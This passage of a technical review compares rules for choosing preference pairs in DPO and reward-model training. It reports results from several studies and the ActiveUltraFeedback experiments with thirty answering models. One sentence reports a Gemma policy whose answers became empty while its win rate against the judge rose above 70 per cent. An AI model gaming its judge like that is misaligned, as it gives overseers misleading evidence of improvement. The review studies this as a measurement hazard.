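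Some wrong labels should end up among those that contradict the policy, even if the policy predicts preferences well. Suppose it correctly gives one response a 95 per cent chance of winning, and annotators make errors uniformly at random on 10 per cent of labels. About 14 per cent of labels will contradict the policy, and two thirds of those will be annotator errors. But if the policy favours the wrong response, the contradicting label is a needed correction, and its loss is the same as that of an error.

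Dropping hard pairs can also remove useful training data. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral 7B scored 30.4 per cent after ordinary DPO and 14.5 per cent after training on only the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping the easiest 60 per cent instead raised the score to 28.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematics examples and partly to answers in the wrong format.

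*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends almost the opposite. It defines difficulty by the same signed difference m, but computes m with a Llama 3 model that has already had preference training, and keeps the 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest values. The theory behind the method assumes that m is positive and favours values near zero. But the selection rule uses the signed value rather than the absolute one, so it first selects pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label.

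The researchers used pairs from four datasets to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. The table gives the Tülu model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 / 70.6 | 16.6 / 68.8 | 17.8 / 70.1 |
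| Skywork | 20.6 / 75.9 | 19.6 / 71.9 | 18.1 / 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 / 73.3 | 17.5 / 70.2 | 18.4 / 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 / 75.2 | 18.6 / 73.9 | 18.7 / 75.6 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in every comparison, by about a point for policies and one to four points for reward models. Training a reward model on all the pairs still worked better than training on the selected ones for three of the four datasets. Length explains some of the advantage, since choosing the longest Skywork pairs gave 73.0 per cent accuracy, which closed more than a quarter of the gap between random selection and the method.

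The researchers did not test the effect of label noise, but one of their results might reflect it. On SHP, keeping only the lowest 5 per cent reduced the reward model's accuracy to 62.8 per cent, well below its accuracy with a random 10 per cent. The most extreme pairs may contain the most wrong labels, or 5 per cent may be too little data.

The paper also reports that its method beats that of Gao and colleagues, but this comparison doesn't settle the disagreement. It describes their method as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, but they actually used held-out loss. It also gave every method 10 per cent of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50 to 60 per cent and warned that training on too few easy pairs hurts performance. Deng and colleagues' results point the other way, since training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins produced a much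 worse policy than training on random pairs.

Neither experiment isolates the near-ties that a low-margin rule would send to annotators. In Chittepu and colleagues' work, a trained policy ranked 71 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, so near-ties would sit around the 71st percentile of difficulty. The pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels would be harder still. Dropping the hardest half would remove both groups, so the improvement might come entirely from removing the second group. Keeping only the hardest tenth would leave out the near-ties.

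## Experiments on the policy's own responses

In 2024, two research groups tested the implicit margin as a rule for choosing which response pairs to label. Both had a policy write the responses, measured the margin with the policy's own implied rewards, and trained the policy with DPO on the pairs they selected. Muldrew and colleagues recommend labelling the pairs with the largest margins, while Yang and colleagues recommend those with the smallest. In 2026, Oh and colleagues tried a large-margin rule on newer models and found no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random.

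### Large margins and a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues worked with small models on two narrow tasks. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had to continue the opening words of IMDB film reviews so that the reviews were positive. A Pythia model with 805 million parameters had to summarize Reddit posts.

In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 4,000 review openings or 2,048 posts. An acquisition rule picked 128 of the resulting pairs, GPT-4 labelled them, and the researchers trained the policy on all the labels collected so far. They chose GPT-4 as the oracle after it and GPT-3.5 each judged the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

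The experiments compared random selection with three other rules. One took the prompts with the highest entropy, one took the pairs with the largest implicit margins, and a combined rule kept high-entropy prompts and then took the pairs with the largest margins among them. The table shows win rates averaged over nine runs, measured against the untrained model's reviews for the review task and against human-written summaries for the summarization task.

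| Task | Labels | Random | High entropy | Large margin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

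The rules did about equally well on the first 128 labels, as expected, because every implicit margin was still zero. After that, the large-margin rule beat random selection by 1 to 6 points. Its lead was largest on reviews after 256 labels, at more than six times its standard error. Random selection would have needed roughly 450 labels to reach the same win rate, if its win rate rose linearly between 256 and 512 labels. On summaries, 384 large-margin labels did better than 512 random ones. The one-point lead there at 256 labels could easily be noise.

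Entropy added little. On its own, it did no better than random selection on reviews and beat it by a point or two on summaries. Combined with the margin, it gained 2 points in the later review rounds but had no consistent effect on summaries. Estimating it also takes several sampled responses per prompt, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

### The gradient explanation

They attribute the gain to the weight in the DPO gradient, which is highest when the policy confidently favours the wrong response. They plotted the policy's predictions for the selected pairs, and the large-margin rule did select many pairs that the policy confidently got wrong.

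The way they trained the policy makes this explanation doubtful. After every round, they reset the policy to its initial parameters and trained it again on all the labels, so every pair starts each training run with a weight of 0.5, even one that the previous round's policy got confidently wrong.

The weight could rise again during training if the older labels teach the policy the same mistake. But the correcting label is now in the training set from the start and counteracts that mistake. The researchers also trained the policy for 50 passes over the review labels or 70 over the summary labels, so that training would converge. With that much training, the size of the first updates probably matters less than which preferences the labels record.

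An extra experiment on the review task fits the explanation better. In it, Muldrew and colleagues kept the model weights from one round to the next and took a single gradient step on each new batch, so a confident mistake kept its high weight. Over three runs, the large-margin rule clearly beat random selection.

Large margins could also have helped by selecting pairs with a clear contrast in sentiment. Two continuations of the same review may be equally cheerful, and GPT-4 had to pick one anyway. Once the policy has learned something about sentiment, a pair with a large implicit margin is more likely to contain one positive and one negative review. The rule would then help even if the policy already predicted most of the winners correctly. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the previous one, and they don't include a small-margin rule.

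### Small margins after a warm start

Yang and colleagues used a warm start, meaning they began selecting pairs only after the policy had received some preference training. They trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. They then trained it for a single pass on pairs selected from its own responses to 20,000 new instructions, with PairRM as the oracle.

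Pairs with the smallest margins produced the best policies, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same whether the researchers ranked pairs within each prompt or across the collection. They measured win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, using either PairRM or GPT-4 as the judge. They plotted most of these win rates without listing the values, so the order of the selection rules is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

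The most persuasive comparison comes from the rankings across the collection, where the researchers selected progressively more pairs. At 15,000 pairs, the small-margin rule leaves out the quarter of the collection with the largest margins, and adding that quarter made the policy markedly worse. The large-margin rule at 15,000 leaves out the quarter with the smallest margins, and adding it made the policy markedly better. Both changes added 5,000 labels and lengthened training equally, so the amount of data can't explain their opposite effects.

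It is less clear why the large margins hurt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to pairs about which it is already confident. They favor small margins because a small margin may show that the policy has not yet learned to tell the two responses apart. Both ideas treat the implicit margin as a measure of what the policy has learned, but it was a weak measure. The next table shows how often the policy's implied rewards matched PairRM's choice of winner.

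| How the researchers chose the pairs | Smallest margins | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Within each prompt | 55.0% | 63.1% |
| Across the collection | 54.1% | 60.7% |

Even at the largest margins within each prompt, the policy was wrong about 37 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose the better response about 63 per cent of the time at a true margin of only 0.54. A large implicit margin in this experiment therefore doesn't indicate a clear difference in quality, such as the one between A and D in the earlier example. The poor results for large implicit margins are little evidence about pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

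The accuracies also weaken the argument that small-margin pairs work better because their labels are less predictable. A label has 0.99 bits of entropy if the policy predicts the winner correctly 55 per cent of the time, and 0.95 bits if it does so 63 per cent of the time. By this measure, the large-margin labels carried 96 per cent as much information as the small-margin ones. That difference seems too small to explain why large-margin pairs produced worse policies than randomly selected pairs did.

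Length is another possible explanation, since long responses tend to have larger implicit margins. But when the researchers normalized the margins by length and chose the largest within each prompt, the resulting policy won only 50.8 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained using unnormalized margins. If long responses were causing the harm, normalization should have helped more. Choosing the largest margins may also select pairs that differ strongly in some trait the policy has learned to favour, which training then exaggerates. Nobody has tested this in their setup.

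### Three rounds of labelling

The advantage of small margins lasted when Yang and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each of 10,000 instructions. The researchers took the smallest-margin pair for each instruction and labelled the 5,000 of these with the smallest margins. The policy trained on these pairs improved in all three rounds. A comparison policy trained on 5,000 random pairs per round improved moderately for the first round or two and then got worse.

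The small-margin policy also beat one that used 30,000 examples in a single round. The researchers credit the ranking across the collection, but the small-margin policy also had three rounds, so its later pairs came from a policy that had already improved. These fresh responses could account for some or all of the advantage.

A further test varied how much of the work happened in each round, using 30,000 instructions in total and always selecting small margins.

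| Instructions per round | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should spend more of the budget early, because a better policy then generates the responses for later rounds. Starting small does worse under both judges, but the other two schedules are too close to rank. PairRM gave every policy a win rate 6 or 7 points higher than GPT-4 did. The policies may have learned PairRM's preferences, since it supplied the training labels, or PairRM may just be a more lenient judge of these answers.

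These experiments measure the annotation budget by the number of pairs, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs are harder to annotate than others. If people need longer to decide between close responses, the same money would buy fewer labels under a small-margin rule than this budget implies.

### A large-margin rule on newer models

Oh and colleagues returned to the combined rule from 2024. Because it favours large margins, their results don't test low-margin selection.

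The experiments used Gemma 2B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on up to three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, giving helpful ones and following general instructions from UltraFeedback. Each policy started from a supervised fine-tuned model with no preference training, and training continued from its current weights as new labels arrived. The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Beaver and Skywork) and three versions of GPT-5. The model that labelled the pairs also compared the final policy with the starting one, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

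Because a policy can learn to win its judge's comparisons without improving, the experiments also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one Gemma run with Beaver as the labeller, responses averaged 206 characters at the start and all 16 sampled responses were empty by the end, yet the win rate had risen above 70 per cent.

The researchers tested 27 combinations of task, labeller and model, with three runs for each rule. This table shows eight of these combinations. Each cell gives the win rate, followed by the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

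| Task | Labeller | Model | Random | Large-margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% / +0.5 | 66.4% / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% / −9.6 | 75.9% / +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% / −12.4 | 97.4% / −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5% / −1.6 | 72.0% / −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 62.3% / +0.6 | 64.3% / −0.6 |
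| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% / +0.1 | 49.0% / +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% / +1.1 | 43.9% / −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6% / −9.4 | 61.5% / −9.5 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection gives little or no benefit over random selection, but their full results look somewhat worse than that for the large-margin rule. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. With each of the three GPT-5 models as labeller on UltraFeedback, random selection raised the win rate to between 53 and 58 per cent, while the large-margin rule left it at 49 to 52 per cent, roughly where it started.

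The large-margin rule led by more than 2 points in only six combinations, and in all six the random policies had lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average. In the 20 combinations that remain after excluding the seven where either rule lost that much, random selection led in 16, by more than 4 points in 11 of those, and was never more than 2 points behind. The combinations share models and labellers, so they aren't 20 independent tests, but the pattern resembles the one Yang and colleagues found, with random pairs ahead of large margins.

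### Collapses and computing cost

Excluding those seven combinations would be unfair to the large-margin rule if the rule prevents collapses. Oh and colleagues suggest that it might, at least for fragile models. On the harmlessness task, Gemma lost 9.6 points of accuracy with random selection and Beaver's labels, and 12.4 points with random selection and DeBERTa's labels. With the large-margin rule, its accuracy barely changed with either set of labels.

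Each of these averages comes from three runs. The loss of 9.6 points has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. The difference between the rules may therefore be due to one bad run with each labeller.

Across all 27 combinations, random selection had an average loss above 9 points in six, and the large-margin rule in three. If each of these losses reflects one collapsed run, random selection collapsed in six of its 81 runs and the large-margin rule in three of its 81. A split at least that favourable to the large-margin rule would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The rule also didn't reliably protect Gemma, which lost more than 9 points under both rules with Skywork's labels on UltraFeedback.

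The large-margin rule's benefit is uncertain, and it took 20.2 times as long per cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy, 181 seconds instead of 9 on the same hardware. Most of the extra time goes into generating candidate responses and computing their entropy and margins. A developer who pays people for labels might accept the extra time if the rule reduced the number of labels needed. With a cheap AI judge, labeling more random pairs would usually be simpler.

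### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 774M, Pythia 805M | Llama 3 8B | Four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Earlier preference training | None | DPO on 10,000 examples | None |
| Weights after each round | Reset to the start | Kept | Kept |
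| Tasks | Film reviews, Reddit summaries | General instructions | Harmlessness, helpfulness, general instructions |
| Labels | Up to 768 | Up to 20,000 in one round | About 10,000, judging by the training settings |
| Oracle | GPT-4 | PairRM | Three reward models, three GPT-5 models |
| Large margins against random | Better | Worse | Usually no better, often worse |
| Small margins against random | Not tested | Better | Not tested |

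Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the policy's starting point. In their reading, the earlier work assumes very few labels and a cold start, meaning a policy with no preference training. Under these conditions, large-margin pairs produce larger gradients and change the policy more. After a warm start, the policy has already learned the easy distinctions and benefits more from pairs it can't yet separate.

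The gradient part of this explanation conflicts with the reset described above, which gives every pair the same initial weight. It also fits poorly with the 2026 results. Oh and colleagues used a cold start and did not reset the policy's weights, so a confident mistake could produce a large update, as the theory requires, but the large-margin rule still did not consistently beat random selection. However, their policies received far more labels, and an early advantage could have disappeared by the end of training.

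The warm start may also have done little to align the policy with PairRM's preferences before the first round. After DPO on 10,000 examples, Yang and colleagues' policy still predicted PairRM's choices only slightly better than chance on close pairs. If the warm-up labels were UltraFeedback's own, they reflected another judge's preferences.

The number of labels may be a simpler explanation. With 128 labels per round, a few uninformative pairs waste a noticeable share of the labels, and a large-margin rule at least avoids most near-copies. With thousands of labels, the training data contain plenty of clear contrasts anyway, so further ones add less. The review task fits this account, since the rule's lead over random selection shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. However, random selection was already winning 88 per cent of comparisons by then, which left less room for improvement.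 On summaries the lead grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 points at 512. No experiment has followed the same policy from a few hundred labels to many thousands.

Small margins probably did well partly because PairRM, as a fixed reward model, labels even near-ties consistently. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge of their policies, which guards against the policy merely learning PairRM's quirks, but the training labels still lacked the randomness of human ones. This consistency doesn't explain why large margins did worse than random pairs, though. Random selection also beat the large-margin rule when GPT-4's successors labelled the pairs, so this result isn't specific to reward models.

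Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern base models. They argue that a well-trained model needs only a little adjustment, and that its own responses are varied enough for it to learn what it needs from random pairs. This would explain a tie between the rules, but not why random selection won by 19 points on one harmlessness test while accuracy stayed stable under both rules. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on Llama 3 8B, a far stronger model than GPT-2, where the choice of pairs made a clear difference.

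The entropy step is another possible explanation for the losses. Both versions of the combined rule compute entropy from the probability of the whole response, which tends to fall with every additional token. Prompts that call for long answers therefore tend to have high entropy, and the rule may concentrate the labels on them. Oh and colleagues did not test large margins without this step, so some of the losses may come from the choice of prompts. The entropy step can't explain all the losses, because Yang and colleagues didn't use entropy and large margins still did worse than random pairs.

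The tasks may matter as much as the models. GPT-4 judged the film reviews mainly on how positive they were, so the policy had to learn roughly one quality. According to the earlier Fisher calculation, clear contrasts suit a task like that, while near-ties suit general instructions, where the policy has to weigh many qualities. If the difference in tasks explains the results, a small-margin rule should do badly on the review task even after a warm start, whereas it should do well if the cold start explains them. The models in that experiment have fewer than a billion parameters, so this test would take little compute.

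## An experiment with responses from thirty models

When one policy writes every response, even the pairs with the widest margins may contain answers of similar quality. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich instead collected answers from thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the same prompt could have an excellent answer and a useless one. Selection rules that favored wide gaps in quality produced much better policies than random selection. The advantage was smaller and less certain for reward models.

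### The labelling loop

The main experiment works through about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in batches of 64. All thirty models answer each prompt, and an ensemble then predicts a reward for every answer. The ensemble has 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model. Their average prediction is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation of their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. These two numbers give error bounds for each answer:

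bounds = mean ± k · deviation,

where k is 1 or 2, depending on the rule.

An acquisition rule selects two of the thirty answers based on the bounds. A judge model, Qwen3 235B, scores both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average becomes the chosen response. The researchers then retrain the ensemble on the labels collected so far and move on to the next batch.

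Each response's score is the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each digit, rather than a single whole number. Comparing these averages almost always produces a winner. In a test on about 61,000 pairs, whole-number scores tied 14.7 per cent of the time and averaged ratings never did.

After the last batch, the researchers no longer use the ensemble. They start again from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and train two new models on the selected pairs, a policy with DPO and an ordinary reward model.

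### Five rules and three responses

Given the bounds, the best-case chance that response i beats response j is σ(upper bound of i − lower bound of j), and the worst-case chance is σ(lower bound of i − upper bound of j).

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. InfoMax picks the pair with the largest gap between the best-case and worst-case chance that one response beats the other. Like the mutual information described earlier, this rule favours pairs whose labels the ensemble can't yet predict, and the shape of the logistic function also makes it favour low margins. If a score difference is uncertain by 1 in either direction, the chance spans 46 percentage points around a tie but only 10 around a difference of 3.

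Double Thompson sampling looks for good responses by drawing a random score for each response from between its bounds. It takes the response with the highest score, then redraws until a different response scores highest. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes the method as a way to find the single best answer with a limited number of comparisons. MaxMinLCB has a similar aim but uses no random draws. It takes the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating its toughest opponent, and pairs it with that opponent.

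The other two rules apply the delta learning hypothesis and aim to select pairs with a wide gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random scores twice and pairs the highest-scoring response in the first draw with the lowest-scoring response in the second. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest best-case chance of beating the other.

Suppose a new prompt has three responses, and each response's bounds are one standard deviation below and above its mean. Response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its bounds are 1.8 and 2.2. B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its bounds are −0.2 and 0.2. C has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its bounds are −1 and 2.

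| Pair | Difference in means | Worst-case chance | Best-case chance | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 83% | 92% | 8 points |
| A over C | 1.5 | 45% | 96% | 51 points |
| C over B | 0.5 | 23% | 90% | 67 points |

A rule that used only the means would pick A and B. DeltaUCB picks A and C, because C might turn out to be much worse than B. InfoMax picks B and C, the pair whose winner is most uncertain under the ensemble. DRTS picks A and B about two thirds of the time and A and C nearly all the rest, so it mostly chooses the clear contrast but sometimes tests whether C, the uncertain response, is the bad one.

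MaxMinLCB also picks A and C, but for the opposite reason. C is the only response that could plausibly beat A. If a fourth response had a mean of 1.9 and a deviation of 0.2, MaxMinLCB would pair it with A, as double Thompson sampling usually would, and the annotator would compare two good answers that are hard to tell apart. DeltaUCB would still pick A and C.

### Gains for the policy and the reward model

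Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with four simpler methods. Random selection picks any two responses. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty and takes the best and the worst. The UltraFeedback method scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen needs no judge, since it always marks the response from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from Qwen3 0.6B.

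The next table shows the average judge scores of the selected responses and the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The policy gain is an average over four benchmarks, where the starting model scored 50.6. The reward-model gain is on RewardBench 2, where it scored 29.0.

| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
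|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

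The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as significant. By this standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB are tied on policies and far ahead of random selection. They also match or beat MaxMin with a fifteenth of its judgments, so the ensemble's predictions were good enough to find wide gaps without scoring every response.

The thresholds look too generous for the reward models. When the researchers repeated the whole selection process with five random seeds, the DRTS reward models had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is more than the threshold. The averages over these five runs were also lower than the figures in the table:

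| Rule | Policy gain, in the table | Policy gain, five runs | Reward-model gain, in the table | Reward-model gain, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 12.7 | 11.4 | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 10.1 | 33.9 | 28.2 |

Tuning may explain part of the drop. For every rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers searched a grid of 12 settings and kept those with the best benchmark results, choosing separately for policies and reward models. Random selection has none of these settings. Even if the settings made no difference, the best of 12 noisy results would lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. That would account for the drop in the DRTS reward model's results, but not for the DeltaUCB reward model's drop of five standard deviations.

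The policy result still clearly holds after this correction, with 10 or 11 points against 4.6 for random selection. The reward-model result does not hold, since the averages of 27.7 and 28.2 are about level with random selection's 27.8 and slightly below InfoMax's 29.7, though the random-selection and InfoMax scores come from single runs.

### The four benchmarks

The policy benchmarks are GSM8K, IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions), and AlpacaEval 2. The gains vary greatly across these benchmarks.

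| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 8.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 6.7 |
| DeltaQwen | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 7.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 supplies more than half of the total gain for DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen. Its judge may also share some preferences with the judge that labelled the pairs. Without AlpacaEval 2, the lead of DRTS over random selection falls from 8.1 points to 4.7, and DRTS moves ahead of DeltaQwen. Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA. On mathematics and instruction following, DeltaUCB beats random selection by less than a point on average.

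Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other collections of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts. DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 8.8 and 11.4 points on average, random selection between 3.3 and 5.2, and InfoMax no more than 2.0. All of these results used the same judge and the same thirty models, so they show that the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB doesn't depend on the UltraFeedback prompts.

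### The gap or the chosen response

The judge scores here suggest that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen one, whereas Pan and colleagues found that quality mattered far more. The chosen responses averaged 4.75 for both DRTS and the UltraFeedback method, but the rejected ones averaged 1.97 for DRTS and 3.81 for UltraFeedback. The policy gained 12.7 points with DRTS and 3.6 with UltraFeedback. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB had better chosen responses than either but gained only about 2 points.

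Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to the policy or the benchmark. The source of the rejected responses is a more likely explanation. Because the pool includes models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, the worst answer usually comes from a weak model, so some of the gain may come from the stylistic shortcuts that Curci and colleagues describe.

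A wider gap wasn't always better. DeltaQwen produced the best policy with an average gap of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for MaxMin. Its pairs always contrast the same two models, and that consistency may help DPO.

The pool itself made a large difference. The researchers reran DRTS with smaller sets of models and measured the policy gain:

| Models that answered | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
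| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

A rule can select pairs with wide quality gaps only if the candidates differ enough in quality. With the 15 largest models, nearly every answer was good, and DRTS did about as badly as the rules that deliberately compare two strong answers. Responses from the 15 smallest models were much more useful, although the best of them were presumably worse than the best from the largest models.

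### Fewer labels, more computation

The wide-gap rules also needed fewer pairs. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. If human labels worked as well as the judge's, this would cut the labelling budget by at least five sixths for a developer who pays people to compare answers.

With an AI judge, the saving may disappear. Generating thirty answers to every UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 GPU hours, judging them all took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. If these times scale with the number of answers, DRTS on 10,000 prompts would need about 110 GPU hours, nearly all of it to generate answers that the judge never labels. Random selection on all 60,000 prompts needs only two answers to each, so generation and judging together would take about 80 GPU hours. DRTS would still give the better policy, but it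 would need more compute than random selection. Using the pool of ten models would reduce the GPU hours DRTS needs.

Reward models improved more gradually, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match one trained on a full dataset without active selection.

### Why a reward model needs different pairs

The difference is clearest for DeltaQwen, which gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model, 18 points behind random selection. A DPO policy can already write a decent answer and mainly needs a direction in which to move, which the same contrast repeated thousands of times can provide. A reward model, however, has to rank other models' answers, which contain many kinds of errors. If all its training pairs come from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, it can fit the labels by learning to tell those two models apart, which helps little on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues also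 attribute the reward model's poor result to a lack of diversity.

InfoMax has the reverse problem. It tended to select responses from smaller and older models, whose answers vary unpredictably in quality. Those pairs expose a reward model to many kinds of failure, but the chosen responses averaged only 3.67, so a policy was often trained to imitate mediocre answers.

The published results for *ActiveUltraFeedback* break the reward-model gains down by domain.

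| Method | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.3 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 41.7 | 31.0 |
| InfoMax | 46.3 | 28.7 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 50.9 | 29.6 |
| DRTS | 41.2 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 11.4 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| DeltaUCB | 42.3 | 55.3 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 19.5 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Focus tests whether a reward model prefers answers that stay on topic. It accounts for nearly all of DeltaUCB's lead over random selection, and the two rules that compare strong answers gained almost nothing on it. A reward model trained on few bad answers may not learn to recognise off-topic ones. InfoMax did best on factuality and safety, where the errors are often subtler.

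Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, offer a theory of this trade-off. They study reward models trained on pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N samples. Let F(y) be the share of possible responses that are no better than y. If the rejected response is an independent sample and no single response is very common, the margin that the reward model should learn between A and B is approximately

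(N − 1) · log(F(A) / F(B)).

For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the margin is 0.7 with two samples and 20 with thirty samples. Estimation errors are much less likely to reverse a margin of 20, so each label is more useful.

The drawback is a narrower range of comparisons. Both responses come from the worse half of the distribution only if all N samples do, which has a probability of 1/2ᴺ. That is a quarter with two samples, 0.4 per cent with eight and about one in a billion with thirty. When N is large, the reward model has to rank two mediocre answers without having been trained on any such comparison.

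In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, larger values of N gave better reward models when labels were scarce. With about 8,000 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as good, and with 131,000 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On real UltraFeedback prompts, smaller values of N eventually matched larger ones but never beat them. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when labels were scarce, and about equally well when they were plentiful.

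This would explain why random selection is so competitive for reward models, since the experiments with thirty models used at least tens of thousands of labels. On the largest collection, with 272,000 prompts, the reward model trained on randomly selected pairs gained 36.0 points, compared with 38.3 for DeltaUCB, 34.8 for DRTS and 30.6 for InfoMax. The result on the collection of 140,000 prompts fits this explanation less well, because DRTS was 4 points ahead of random selection there.

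### Other training losses

The advantage of wide gaps shrank when the researchers trained the policy with SimPO or IPO instead of DPO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two responses instead of always rewarding a larger one.

| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| MaxMin | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
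| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| Double Thompson | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

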